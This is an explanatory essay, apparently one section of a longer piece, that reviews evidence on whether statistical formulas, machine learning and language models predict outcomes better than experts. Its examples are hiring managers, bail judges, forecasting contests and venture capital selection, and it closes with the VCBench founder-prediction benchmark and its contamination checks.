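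A more serious worry is that researchers fit a formula to a set of cases and then score it on those same cases. One sample in Kuncel and colleagues' analysis had only 35 people, and a formula using at least six kinds of information reached a correlation of 0.78 with their job performance. Much of that correlation is probably luck. The "new cases" column in the table is meant to remove the effect of luck, but its figures come from a statistical correction, not from testing the formulas on new cases.

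Eight of the 25 comparisons used formulas with equal weights, which avoid overfitting. These formulas were simple averages or sums of the experts' own assessment scores, and they outperformed the experts in all eight comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.17. Overfitting therefore can't explain all of the formulas' advantage.

Counting correct answers can also confuse accuracy with caution. A doctor who fears missing a serious illness will send more healthy patients for tests than a formula with a stricter cut-off, and will look less accurate on some measures and more accurate on others. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that differences between doctors and formulas in diagnosis probably come from such cut-offs, and that the better method depends on the harm done by each kind of mistake. Weighing those harms is a matter of valuation rather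 than prediction. This problem affects studies that count hits and misses, including many in medicine, but not the hiring studies, which use correlations.

Defenders of expert judgment also argue that a formula goes out of date when circumstances change, while an expert adapts. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main components of a manager's job have stayed much the same for decades, and that a weighted sum keeps working unless a cue starts to predict the opposite outcome, which they say nobody has observed in hiring. None of the meta-analyses tested how well experts and formulas predict when circumstances change. Their argument is also less reassuring for investors, who back companies in markets that may not have existed five years earlier.

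Studies with unwelcome results may never have been published. Kaufmann and Wittmann used a statistical method that looks for gaps in the pattern of results and estimated that 12 tasks were missing. Adding estimates for them raised the model's average lead from 0.07 to 0.10, so they found no sign that unpublished failures had inflated it. However, the meta-analyses share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if each had used separate evidence. For example, Kuncel and colleagues' list includes both the Minnesota counselors and the Oregon admissions committee, and Kaufmann and Wittmann's list also includes the Oregon committee.

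### Which decisions the studies cover

Health, psychology and education dominate this research. Kaufmann and Wittmann suspect that the earlier meta-analyses understated the models' advantage by leaving out outcomes such as weather and prices, because models in their own data did best when there was an objective outcome to predict, with an average lead of 0.08. But more than half of that lead comes from two studies of students, one on marathon times and the other on grades. Professional weather forecasters and their models were almost exactly level, and in business the average lead was only 0.02. The ten business tasks are the closest these meta-analyses come to investing:

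| Judges | What they predicted | Model's lead over the judges |
|---|---|---|
| 13 executives, managers and sales staff | Advertising sales of *Time* magazine | 0.07 |
| 16 agency managers | Success of life insurance salesmen | −0.08 |
| 43 bank loan officers | Bankruptcy of large companies | 0.03 |
| 3 loan officers | Loan repayment by big firms | 0.09 |
| 3 loan officers | Loan repayment by small firms | 0.02 |
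| 38 security analysts | Returns on securities | 0.03 |
| 5 securities analysts | Returns on common stocks | 0.06 |
| 47 students | Changes in stock prices | 0.06 |
| 24 students | Sales | −0.07 |
| 52 business students | A company's stock price | 0.02 |

The professional investors in this list judged securities from financial profiles, and none of them chose among start-ups with no sales. The agency managers, who did better than their models, had the task most like judging a founder, and in one version they had 64 cues to work with. A single result like that could easily be due to chance. A lead in this table also doesn't mean that the judge or the model predicted well, since a model can be slightly better than an analyst when both are close to guessing.

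Most judges in these studies worked from written profiles. They judged between 20 and 440 cases of the same kind, using cues already recorded for them, and the researchers knew or later learned how each case turned out. A venture capitalist's first screening of applications is roughly like this, but choosing a research problem usually isn't. In the academic studies that Kuncel and colleagues and Kaufmann and Wittmann list, judges predicted how students would perform, and none predicted whether a research idea would work.

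## When do experts beat the formula?

Recht argues that formulas win these comparisons almost by definition because of three conditions Meehl set. The question must have only a few possible answers, as when predicting whether a prisoner will violate parole. All the information must be machine-readable, and the predictions must be scored by an average over many cases.

Sorting the cases into groups with identical recorded information shows why these terms favour a formula. A rule has to make the same prediction for everyone in a group, so the best prediction depends only on the scoring method and on q, the share of the group for whom the outcome occurs. One common method, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the predicted probability p and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. The best prediction is p = q, because that minimises the group's score, q(1−p)² + (1−q)p².

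For example, suppose 100 start-ups hand in identical application forms and 20 of them survive for five years. A formula that gives each a 20% chance scores 0.16. An investor who can't tell them apart, but gives 40% to 50 of them and 0% to the rest, scores 0.20. If she has some ability, and 15 of the 20 survivors are among her 50 favourites, she scores 0.16 and only ties with the formula, because her forecasts are too extreme. With forecasts of 30% and 10%, she would have scored 0.15 and beaten the formula.

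So an expert can still beat the formula by noticing differences between cases that look the same on record. Recht's proof is also about the best possible rule, which uses rates that nobody knows in advance. A real formula has to estimate those rates from past cases, and the rates change over time. Recht notes that medical risk scores may go unrevised for decades even though they become ineffective within years. The proof also doesn't explain why formulas with equal weights succeed, since nobody fitted those weights to outcomes.

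An investor's first screening of applications meets the three conditions fairly well. Tactical research taste meets them in part. A researcher choosing among four experiments has few options and soon sees a result, but much of the relevant information is in notes, code and graphs. Choosing a research problem meets them least, because someone has to think of the options first and people may never agree on how the choice turned out. Meehl himself thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

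### Broken-leg cues

In Meehl's best-known example of an expert using information that a formula leaves out, a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put his chance of going near zero. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare to have been worth recording.

Meehl accepted that people notice such things, but said someone should keep score of the predictions they make on this basis, because almost every case has something unusual about it and most unusual facts don't matter. Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 70 right, and an expert reverses 20 of them. If the expert picks the 20 at random, he will typically reverse 14 correct predictions and six wrong ones, and the number right will fall to 62. He improves on the formula only if it is wrong in more than half of the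 cases he reverses, although it is wrong in only 30% of cases overall.

### People who may overrule a formula

Two large studies kept score in this way. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms filling the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire anyone. Because the firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer. That mattered to the firms, which paid for several weeks of training and typically lost a worker after 99 days.

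Once the test was in use, 445 managers hired 91,000 people from about 400,000 applicants. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions open to them. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. Some of the applicants they passed over got a job at the same site in a later month, so their stays could be compared with those of the people hired first. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red did, and yellows stayed 12% longer. Exceptions also brought no detectable gain in output per hour at the firms that measured it, so managers weren't giving up longer stays in return for faster work.

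The data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be yellows whom a manager hired after the greens turned the job down. But the result also held in applicant groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely. A bigger limitation is that the finding is an average across the 445 managers. Some may have been right to overrule the test, and the study does not estimate how many.

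*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates such a share for bail judges. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. A points system scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled it in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

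These decisions are hard to score because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Such missing outcomes are called selective labels, and they also affect investors, who rarely have full results for the companies they turned down. Angelova and colleagues addressed the problem by using the court's near-random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, so the conduct of those defendants shows roughly how all defendants below that score would have behaved. The researchers used this to estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. The shares had to match because a strict judge would otherwise look more accurate just for releasing fewer people.

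| Judges' overrides compared with the algorithm | Result |
|---|---|
| Judges who did worse than the algorithm | 90% |
| Judges who did no better than random overrides (included in the 90%) | nearly 70% |
| Judges who did better than the algorithm | 10% |
| Average change in misconduct | up 2.4 percentage points, or 15% |

The best judges were no more experienced than the rest, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. Angelova and colleagues in effect built a model of each judge from the algorithm's inputs. The better judges beat their models, so they had valid knowledge that the models lacked (a positive C in the lens model equation). The other judges did worse than their models. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more importance to mental health, drug use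 and financial resources, while the others gave more to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

Ten percent of 62 judges is about six people, and the estimates are too imprecise to identify them reliably, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. Few investors make that many investments in a lifetime, and no researcher chooses that many problems. An investment firm may well have a partner whose hunches beat a formula, but it would struggle to identify her from her record.

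### When intuition deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) brought together Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein, who spent much of his studying firefighters and other experts whose intuition works. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They define skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory. This requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, and enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign of skill, because people feel just as sure of intuitions that have no skill behind them.

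Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular incidents and listed the cues they had relied on. Some of these cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The list became the basis of a training programme for new nurses. This is tacit knowledge of the kind Polanyi described, and the interviews made a good part of it explicit.

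Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he infected them himself. An investor risks a milder form of the same mistake when her backing helps a company raise more money and hire better people, because she may take the company's success as proof of her judgment when her investment helped cause it.

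In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on which occupations show real expertise, and Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists:

| Experts did well | Experts did poorly |
|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists |
| Chess masters, test pilots | Personnel selectors, college admissions officers |
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Stockbrokers, intelligence analysts |
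| Accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters | Court judges |

The professions in the right-hand column are much like those in the meta-analyses. Most research comparing experts with formulas studied fields where expertise is weak, so its averages may not apply to fields in the left-hand column. But experts can do well in Shanteau's sense without beating a formula. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually compare professionals with their peers, and a clinician can be better than her colleagues but still predict less accurately than a weighted sum.

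Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will prosper but bad at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, Shanteau lists physicists and mathematicians as skilled, but this doesn't show that they are good at choosing which problems to work on.

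Chess players meet both conditions most clearly. The rules never change, every game ends in a result, and a master learns to recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over about 10,000 hours of practice.

A venture investor meets neither condition well. Kahneman and Klein argue that nobody can reliably predict a share price from public information, since the price would already reflect it. This applies less to start-ups, because a few people negotiate their prices in private, so valid cues may exist. But they would be hard to learn. An investor who makes five investments a year and waits seven years for results will have made 35 before she learns how the first ones turned out, and by then the cues that predict success may have changed.

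Researchers are in between, because they get feedback on tactical taste much sooner than on strategic taste. A confident feeling about which experiment to run next therefore deserves more trust than an equally confident one about which problem will matter in five years, even in the same person.

Regular environments and quick feedback help machines learn as much as they help people, so the conditions that produce good taste don't make it hard to automate. Chess meets both conditions better than almost any other activity, and computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s.

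However, a person can learn without some of the things a formula needs. Kahneman and Klein list the requirements for building an algorithm: a trustworthy set of cues, a measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that will not soon change. The nurses had learned from babies they had seen, before anyone had listed the cues or recorded them for thousands of cases. Experts have the best claim to beat the formula in situations like this, but that claim can expire, as the nurses' partly did once researchers had written the cues down.

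### Experts who supply cues

If experts notice things that formulas lack but combine them badly, they can report what they notice and let a rule combine it. Hillel Einhorn proposed this in *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination* (1972), which reports the study of doctors' biopsy ratings in Hodgkin's disease. The bail study suggests that a court could try something similar by recording the facts about mental health and money that its better judges rely on, then testing whether adding them improves the risk score.

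Organisations usually do the reverse, giving a person the machine's prediction and letting the person make the final decision. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments on such combinations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

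The average includes opposite results. The combination beat both the people and the AI when the people were better to begin with, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. A likely explanation is that people who know a task well can also tell when the AI is wrong, a skill most of the bail judges lacked.

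Combinations also did relatively better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the results concerned creation. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the machine in advance, so the meta-analysis hardly tests Einhorn's arrangement. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since. By the meta-analysis's logic, a person with the final say is now more likely to make the decision worse.

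### What language models change

Recht points out that "machine-readable" covers more than it did in 1954. Older formulas could use an interview or a letter of recommendation only after someone had turned it into numbers, whereas a language model can read the letter directly. This might matter a lot for bail decisions, because the judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. Most of the "private" information that separated good judges from bad ones was therefore in parts of the report that the points system ignored.

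Language models can also handle many broken-leg cues. A conventional formula would need data on past Fridays when people had broken legs. A language model has learned enough about broken legs from its training text to lower its forecast without such data, as long as someone has written down that the person broke a leg. Experts still have an advantage when they know something nobody has written down, such as how a founder behaved at dinner.

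Forecasting contests are a good test of this ability. Each question has a few definite possible answers and contestants' scores are averages, as Recht's argument requires, but the questions differ from one another and most of the evidence is in news reports and other text. The Metaculus Cup, for example, is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, open to people and machines. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) cites two of its questions, who would win Nepal's upcoming elections and whether the US would attack Iran. Formulas have no table of similar past cases to use for such questions, so people could once be expected to beat them.

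That advantage has nearly disappeared. In the summer 2025 cup, a bot run by Metaculus came 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won before. Luck can greatly affect a ranking based on fifty questions, so the trend is more informative than any one ranking.

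Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a more controlled comparison, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals' lead per question has changed as follows:

| Period | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
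| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer 2026 lead is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). But the best professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten finished ahead of every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so bots match the professionals only when good ones are chosen.

ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, provides similar evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in July 2026 that AI models had probably matched superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. But *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's market questions, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A forecaster with no insight could do well on those questions by copying the price, which pools many other people's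 judgments.

These contests test only prediction. Somebody else chooses the questions, the evidence is public, and the answers are known within months. An investor looking at a new company, or a researcher weighing an untried idea, has to decide what to ask and usually has no market price to copy.

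## Do algorithms pick start-ups better than investors?

Early-stage investors reject nearly every company they see, most of them quickly. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) follows a small Chicago firm that considered 8,815 start-ups between 2015 and 2021. About 96% of them dropped out at the first cut. The firm studied the other 366 in depth, scored each on its team, market, product and prospects for further funding or a sale, and invested in 114.

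Algorithms compete with investors mainly at this first cut. They typically use the founders' education and past jobs, the company's industry and location, any money it has already raised, and sometimes text from a website or a pitch. For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (2026), Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at firms that use AI heavily. At one firm, software reduces about a thousand leads a week to a few dozen. Another estimates that only the top 5 to 7% of teams get a partner's attention. The algorithms' data usually doesn't include what investors learn later by meeting the founders.

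The Chicago firm did show some ability to predict. Of the companies it backed, 32% went on to raise more than $10 million, compared with 15% of those it scored and turned down and about 10% of all those it saw. But raising money depends on what other investors think, so this criterion partly measures whether they agreed with the firm. The firm's backing may also have made it easier for companies to raise money, although Jang and Kaplan consider this less likely because the firm gave them little practical help.

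The firm's scores also suggest that it gave some cues the wrong weight, a mistake that a formula can correct. Companies with highly rated teams were more likely to get investment and to raise their first $1 million, but no more likely to raise $10 million. The market and product scores predicted the larger sums better.

### Missing outcomes

Any comparison between an investor and an algorithm runs into selective labels, the problem of missing outcomes that also arose with bail judges.

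Suppose 100 companies apply to an investor. She funds 20, and six of them succeed. An algorithm also picks 20 of the 100. Eight of its picks are companies she funded, and four of those succeeded. She turned down the other 12, so nobody knows how they would have done with funding. The algorithm would have four successes to her six if none of those 12 had succeeded, and ten if half of them had. Its success rate on the eight shared picks is 50%, compared with her 30% overall, but that only shows it can pick out the better companies among those she had already chosen.

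Researchers get around this in three main ways. They show investors and an algorithm the same profiles of companies whose outcomes are already known, test the algorithm only on companies that received funding, or use an outcome recorded for every company.

### The same profiles for both sides

Zacharakis and Meyer (2000), in *The potential of actuarial decision models*, asked whether formulas could improve venture capitalists' decisions. They asked because venture-backed companies survive far more often than others but still fail surprisingly often.

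*The Effectiveness of Simple Decision Heuristics* (Åstebro and Elhedhli, 2006) examines a similar task at the Canadian Innovation Centre, where experts advised inventors on whether their inventions were likely to reach the market. The experts rated each invention on 37 characteristics and then made an overall forecast. Åstebro and Elhedhli reduced the experts' method to a rule that counts good and bad ratings separately. The rule correctly predicted 86% of outcomes in later cases not used to build it.

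The rule still needed the experts' ratings, so it replaced only their way of combining cues. The 86% is also hard to interpret, because most inventions never reach the market. If nine in ten fail, someone with no skill can be right 90% of the time by always predicting failure.

In *Human Versus Computer*, Retterath compared an algorithm with 111 venture capital professionals. He trained the algorithm on data about 77,279 young European companies to predict success or failure within three to five years. It used gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The professionals read one-page profiles of ten companies and chose the five they thought most promising, and the algorithm got the same information. The algorithm did 25% better than the median professional and 29% better than the average.

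This design meets Meehl's requirement that both sides use the same data, and it avoids selective labels because nobody has to invest. But the algorithm makes only one set of choices among ten companies, however many professionals take part, so a lead of 25% could mean five good picks instead of four.

### Sorting the companies that investors funded

Diag Davenport, then finishing a doctorate at the University of Chicago, asked which investments professionals should have skipped. His data, described in Chicago Booth Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (2022), covered 16,054 companies that had been through one of the top 100 accelerators or incubators (programmes that support new companies) between 2009 and 2016. His algorithm used early financial information, the founders' backgrounds, and descriptions of each company's mission and how it made money. He counted a company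 as a success if it later went public, merged, was bought, or reached a late funding round.

Davenport trained the algorithm on companies from 2009 to 2013 and tested it on those from 2014 to 2016, according to LeCompte's *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?* Davenport called an investment predictably bad if its predicted return was lower than that of a readily available alternative, such as a stock index. About half the investments were predictably bad, and they cost investors more than $900 million on some $9 billion invested, according to his abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022). Institutional Investor's *Venture Capitalists Are Making Predictably Bad Investments* reports that only 5% of the companies the algorithm rated as poor investments reached an exit.

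Davenport removes weak companies from the portfolio and puts the money into stocks or bonds, whose returns are known. This avoids the problem of selective labels because he doesn't need to know how a rejected company would have done. His result therefore concerns avoiding bad investments, not finding good ones that everyone missed.

Jang and Kaplan raise a serious objection to Davenport's data, which came from PitchBook, a commercial database that describes companies as they are now, not as they were when investors chose them. The data included the number of board seats each founder held. Successful founders get invited onto boards, so a count made years later could reveal the outcome the algorithm was supposed to predict. This is called hindsight leakage, when information from after a decision gets into the data used to predict its result. Some of the investments that Davenport classed as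 predictably bad may therefore have looked bad only in hindsight.

In *It's a Peoples Game, Isn't It?!* (2020), Blohm, Antretter and colleagues studied 255 business angels (individuals who invest their own money) on a European investment platform. The platform had invited 623 companies to pitch, and the angels funded 51 of them. The researchers trained an algorithm on the other 572 to predict how long a company would survive, judging survival mostly by whether its website still worked. They then ranked the 51 funded companies by predicted risk of failure and built imaginary portfolios from the safest.

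The cues came from public sources such as founders' LinkedIn pages, trade registers and the companies' tweets. To limit hindsight, the researchers used only tweets from a company's first year and only jobs founders had held before starting it. The most useful single cue was how negative the company's tweets were.

Given two companies, the algorithm correctly predicted which would fail first only about 60% of the time. Even so, its portfolios returned an average of 7.26% a year, compared with 2.56% for the angels' real portfolios. The angels had watched live pitches, so the result is evidence against the idea that seeing a founder in person always gives investors an advantage.

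But all the simulated portfolios draw on the same 51 companies, so a few unusually good or bad ones could account for much of the gap, and running more simulations wouldn't change that. The returns are also based largely on the platform's estimates of the companies' value, not on completed sales. And the algorithm chose only among companies the angels had already picked, so it improved on their selection rather than replacing it.

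Some angel investors beat the algorithm. They had made many investments and showed little sign of three biases: a preference for local companies, overconfidence and fear of losses. A minority of the bail judges also beat the algorithm they were compared with, but they did not differ from the other judges in experience.

### Following every company

France's statistical office surveys new companies and its tax authority records their revenue, regardless of who funds them. In *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, Lyonnet and Stern (2025) used these records to follow 121,936 founders. They trained an algorithm on 84,583 companies founded in 1998, 2002 and 2006, and tested it on 37,353 founded in 2010. Its inputs were survey answers that an investor could easily get at a first look, such as the founder's age, education, work history and plans to hire. They measured success by revenue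 after five years.

Investors had backed 120 of the 2010 companies. Lyonnet and Stern compared these with the 120 that the algorithm ranked highest. On a logarithmic scale, with failed companies counted as zero, average revenue was 2.43 for all companies, 2.82 for those with venture backing and 6.05 for the algorithm's picks. Fewer of the algorithm's picks had failed, and more of the survivors were top performers.

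Tax records solve most of the selective labels problem by showing how companies did without venture capital, but they don't show how those companies would have done with it. The comparison is still valid if an investor's money and advice would not have seriously harmed the company, which is a mild assumption.

It is more doubtful that revenue is the right criterion. Nanda (2025), in *Discussion of “Machine Learning about Venture Capital Choices”*, notes that investors look for extreme successes, which shrink when revenue is measured in logarithms. Suppose one portfolio holds ten companies that each earn €400,000 a year, and another holds nine failures and one company that earns €100 million. A venture investor would choose the second, which earns 25 times as much in total, but with revenue in thousands of euros, its average logarithm is about 1.2, compared with 6.0 for the first.

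The algorithm's choices suggest that this matters. In an earlier version of the study, *Venture Capital (Mis)Allocation in the Age of AI* (2022), Lyonnet and Stern report that 91% of the founders it picked had already worked in the same line of business, compared with 52% of those whom investors backed. Only 8% of its founders had started their company mainly because of a new idea, compared with 39% of the investors' founders. The number of people a company employed at the start was one of the algorithm's most influential cues. The algorithm seems to have been good at finding people opening solid businesses in trades they already knew, which is more useful to a bank than to a venture capitalist.

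Lyonnet and Stern tested this objection by restricting the algorithm to companies similar to those the investors had funded. When its picks had to match the funded companies' industries and locations, their estimated return was still 50% higher than the investors'. Matching on growth plans and innovation narrowed the algorithm's lead in revenue but didn't remove it. The algorithm could also usefully rank the 120 funded companies. The return figures depend on assumed prices and valuations, because the French records don't include the terms of each investment.

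The algorithm's lead is much less certain when success is measured by exits. The 2022 version counted a sale, a stock market listing or a later funding round as an exit. The algorithm picked more companies than the investors did, and 11 of its picks (5.8%) had exits, compared with four of theirs (3.3%). The 2025 version counted only sales and listings, and the algorithm's picks had the same number of exits as the investors'. Exits are closer to what investors are paid for, but this measure also favours investors, because they push their companies towards a sale or a listing.

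Nanda also questions whether investors could have funded the companies the algorithm picked. If companies need venture capital to succeed, it is odd that so many did well without it. But if they don't need it, the best ones may never have wanted an investor. The surveys don't record who looked for venture capital, so we don't know whether investors could have funded the companies they missed. This objection doesn't apply to the weak companies they did fund.

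### Exaggerated stereotypes

Lyonnet and Stern also trained a model to predict which companies investors across the whole French market would back. Given one funded and one unfunded company, it ranked the funded one higher 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only the founder's gender, age and education, it did so about 60% of the time.

They then measured how much more investors favoured certain founders than their predicted chance of an exit justified. Relative to the usual rate of funding, investors favoured men by a factor of 1.4, founders based in Paris by 2 and graduates of elite schools by 3.

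Founders who fit these stereotypes do succeed more often on average, but investors treat a modest difference as a large one. Suppose 2% of elite graduates' companies and 1% of other companies reach an exit. An investor who notices that elite graduates are common among the famous successes may come to believe that 6% of their companies do. She is right to count an elite degree in a founder's favor but gives it too much weight, which in the lens model lowers G, the match between her weights and the best ones.

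This part of the study doesn't depend on whether investors could have funded the companies they missed. It is also consistent with the Chicago firm giving team scores too much weight, and with Davenport's suggestion that investors rely too much on founders' backgrounds.

### When neither side can predict

Results were much less encouraging for algorithms in a Nigerian business-plan competition, where the government gave the winners large grants. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success Is Hard* (2019), David McKenzie and Dario Sansone compared how well judges' scores, simple statistical models and machine learning predicted how entrants would do three years later. The researchers had follow-up surveys of both winners and losers, so they also knew how companies the judges had turned down had done.

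The judges' scores did not correlate with survival, employment, sales or profits. A few facts about the entrants, such as gender, age, ability and industry, had some predictive power. Machine learning did not noticeably improve on simple models that used such facts, and all the methods predicted poorly.

The simple models beat the judges, but by too little to help much in picking individual winners. This is a reason not to assume that a more complex algorithm will find patterns that simpler methods miss. The judges may have looked worse than they were, because the entrants they scored had already passed an earlier round, which left fewer obvious differences between them.

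Differences in selectivity may partly explain why the Nigerian and French results seem to conflict. Suppose a formula's predictions correlate only 0.2 with the outcome, and both are normally distributed. The formula would pick the better of two companies just 56% of the time. If it were used to choose half the applicants, the chosen group would be 0.16 standard deviations above average, which is hard to notice. If it were used to choose the top 120 of 37,353, that figure would be about 0.6. A weak predictor can therefore be useful for narrowing thousands of companies to a shortlist, even if it is nearly useless for choosing among the last few.

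The French data also cover almost every kind of new business, from shops to software companies, so some of the algorithm's accuracy probably came from large, obvious differences between types of business. The finalists in a competition differ much less from one another.

### Language models and VCBench

Language models can judge a founder from a written profile without training on start-up data. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on 9,000 anonymised profiles, mostly of founders who started American companies between 2010 and 2018. Each profile lists the founder's education, past jobs, industry and any earlier companies they sold or took public. It includes only information from before the new company began.

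A founder counts as successful if the company raised more than $500 million, or if it sold or went public at a value above $500 million. A founder counts as unsuccessful if the company started with between $100,000 and $4 million and had no exit or substantial further funding within eight years. A founder whose company sold for $100 million belongs to neither group. Leaving out such middling cases probably makes the test easier than real investing.

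The main measures are precision, the share of a model's picks that succeeded, and recall, the share of all successful founders that the model picked. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that were correct, is almost useless in this test. Only 810 of the founders, or 9%, succeeded, so a model that predicted every founder would fail would be 91% accurate.

The table shows four of the nine models. The reported precision and recall are averages over six subsets of the data. The number of picks and the accuracy are calculated from the results for each subset.

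| Model | Founders picked | Picks that succeeded | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 450 | 131 | 29.1% | 16.2% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 64 | 35 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42 | 24 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 4,440 | 560 | 12.6% | 69.1% | 54% |
| Rejecting everyone | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 91% |

DeepSeek-V3 had the highest precision because it picked very few founders, and in one subset of 1,500 it picked none. Gemini 2.5 Flash found most of the successful founders by accepting about half of all applicants. GPT-4o ranked first on the score Chen and colleagues use, which combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight because a bad investment costs money.

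The comparison with investors is indirect, since no investor saw the profiles. In the real market, about 1.9% of such companies succeed by this definition, compared with 3.2% of those backed by Y Combinator, a well-known accelerator, and 5.6% of those backed by leading venture firms. The leading firms thus do 2.9 times as well as the market. GPT-4o's 29.1% is 3.2 times the benchmark's 9%, so Chen and colleagues conclude that it did better than the leading firms.

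They acknowledge that precision doesn't rise in proportion to the overall success rate, which makes the multiples misleading. It is fairer to assume that the leading firms and GPT-4o would each keep picking the same share of future successes and of future failures. On that assumption, the leading firms' 5.6% becomes about 23% in the benchmark, and GPT-4o's 29% becomes about 7% in the real market. This correction widens GPT-4o's lead, but it can't account for the missing middling cases, or for the fact that investors choose only among companies that come to them and accept their money.

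### Do the models already know the answers?

A language model may have read about these founders during training and remember how their companies fared. Chen and colleagues therefore removed names, places and dates, replaced universities with their world ranking, and gave the length of each job as a range. To test the disguise, they asked models to name 300 of the successful founders. The share they identified fell as follows:

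| Version of the profile | Model without web access | Model with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Before anonymisation | 17.2% | 77.0% |
| Final version | 1.3% | 15.1% |

The first column matters more, because the risk is that a model remembers founders from its training. A model that recognised 1.3% of the 810 successful founders would recognise about 11 people. Even if GPT-4o had picked all 11, removing them would lower its precision only from 29% to 27%. DeepSeek-V3 made so few picks that the same correction would lower its precision from 57% to 42%, so the highest precision figures in VCBench are the most sensitive to this problem. Other models may recognise more founders. OpenAI's o3 identified 4.3% in a further check on one subset.

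Recognizing the founders can greatly improve a model's results. When the researchers hid only the founders' names, GPT-4o's precision rose to 46%, and o3 found 21% of the successful founders instead of 7%. The fuller profiles also contained more useful information, but Chen and colleagues suspect that recognition explains more of the improvement than the added information does.

A model can also benefit from hindsight without identifying any founder. VCBench keeps each company's industry, and a model trained on text from the 2020s has information about which industries produced giant companies in the 2010s, which an investor in 2012 had to guess. Testing whether a model can name the founders can't detect this advantage, and anonymisation can't remove it unless it also removes the industry, which is a legitimate cue.

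Ordinary algorithms can have a milder version of the problem. The French model was trained partly on companies founded in 2006, whose five-year revenue nobody knew until 2011, but it was compared with investors who chose companies in 2010. Lyonnet and Stern got similar results when they left out one of the training years, so this probably made little difference. Davenport's training data ended with companies from 2013, and many of their late funding rounds and sales must have come after his test period began in 2014.

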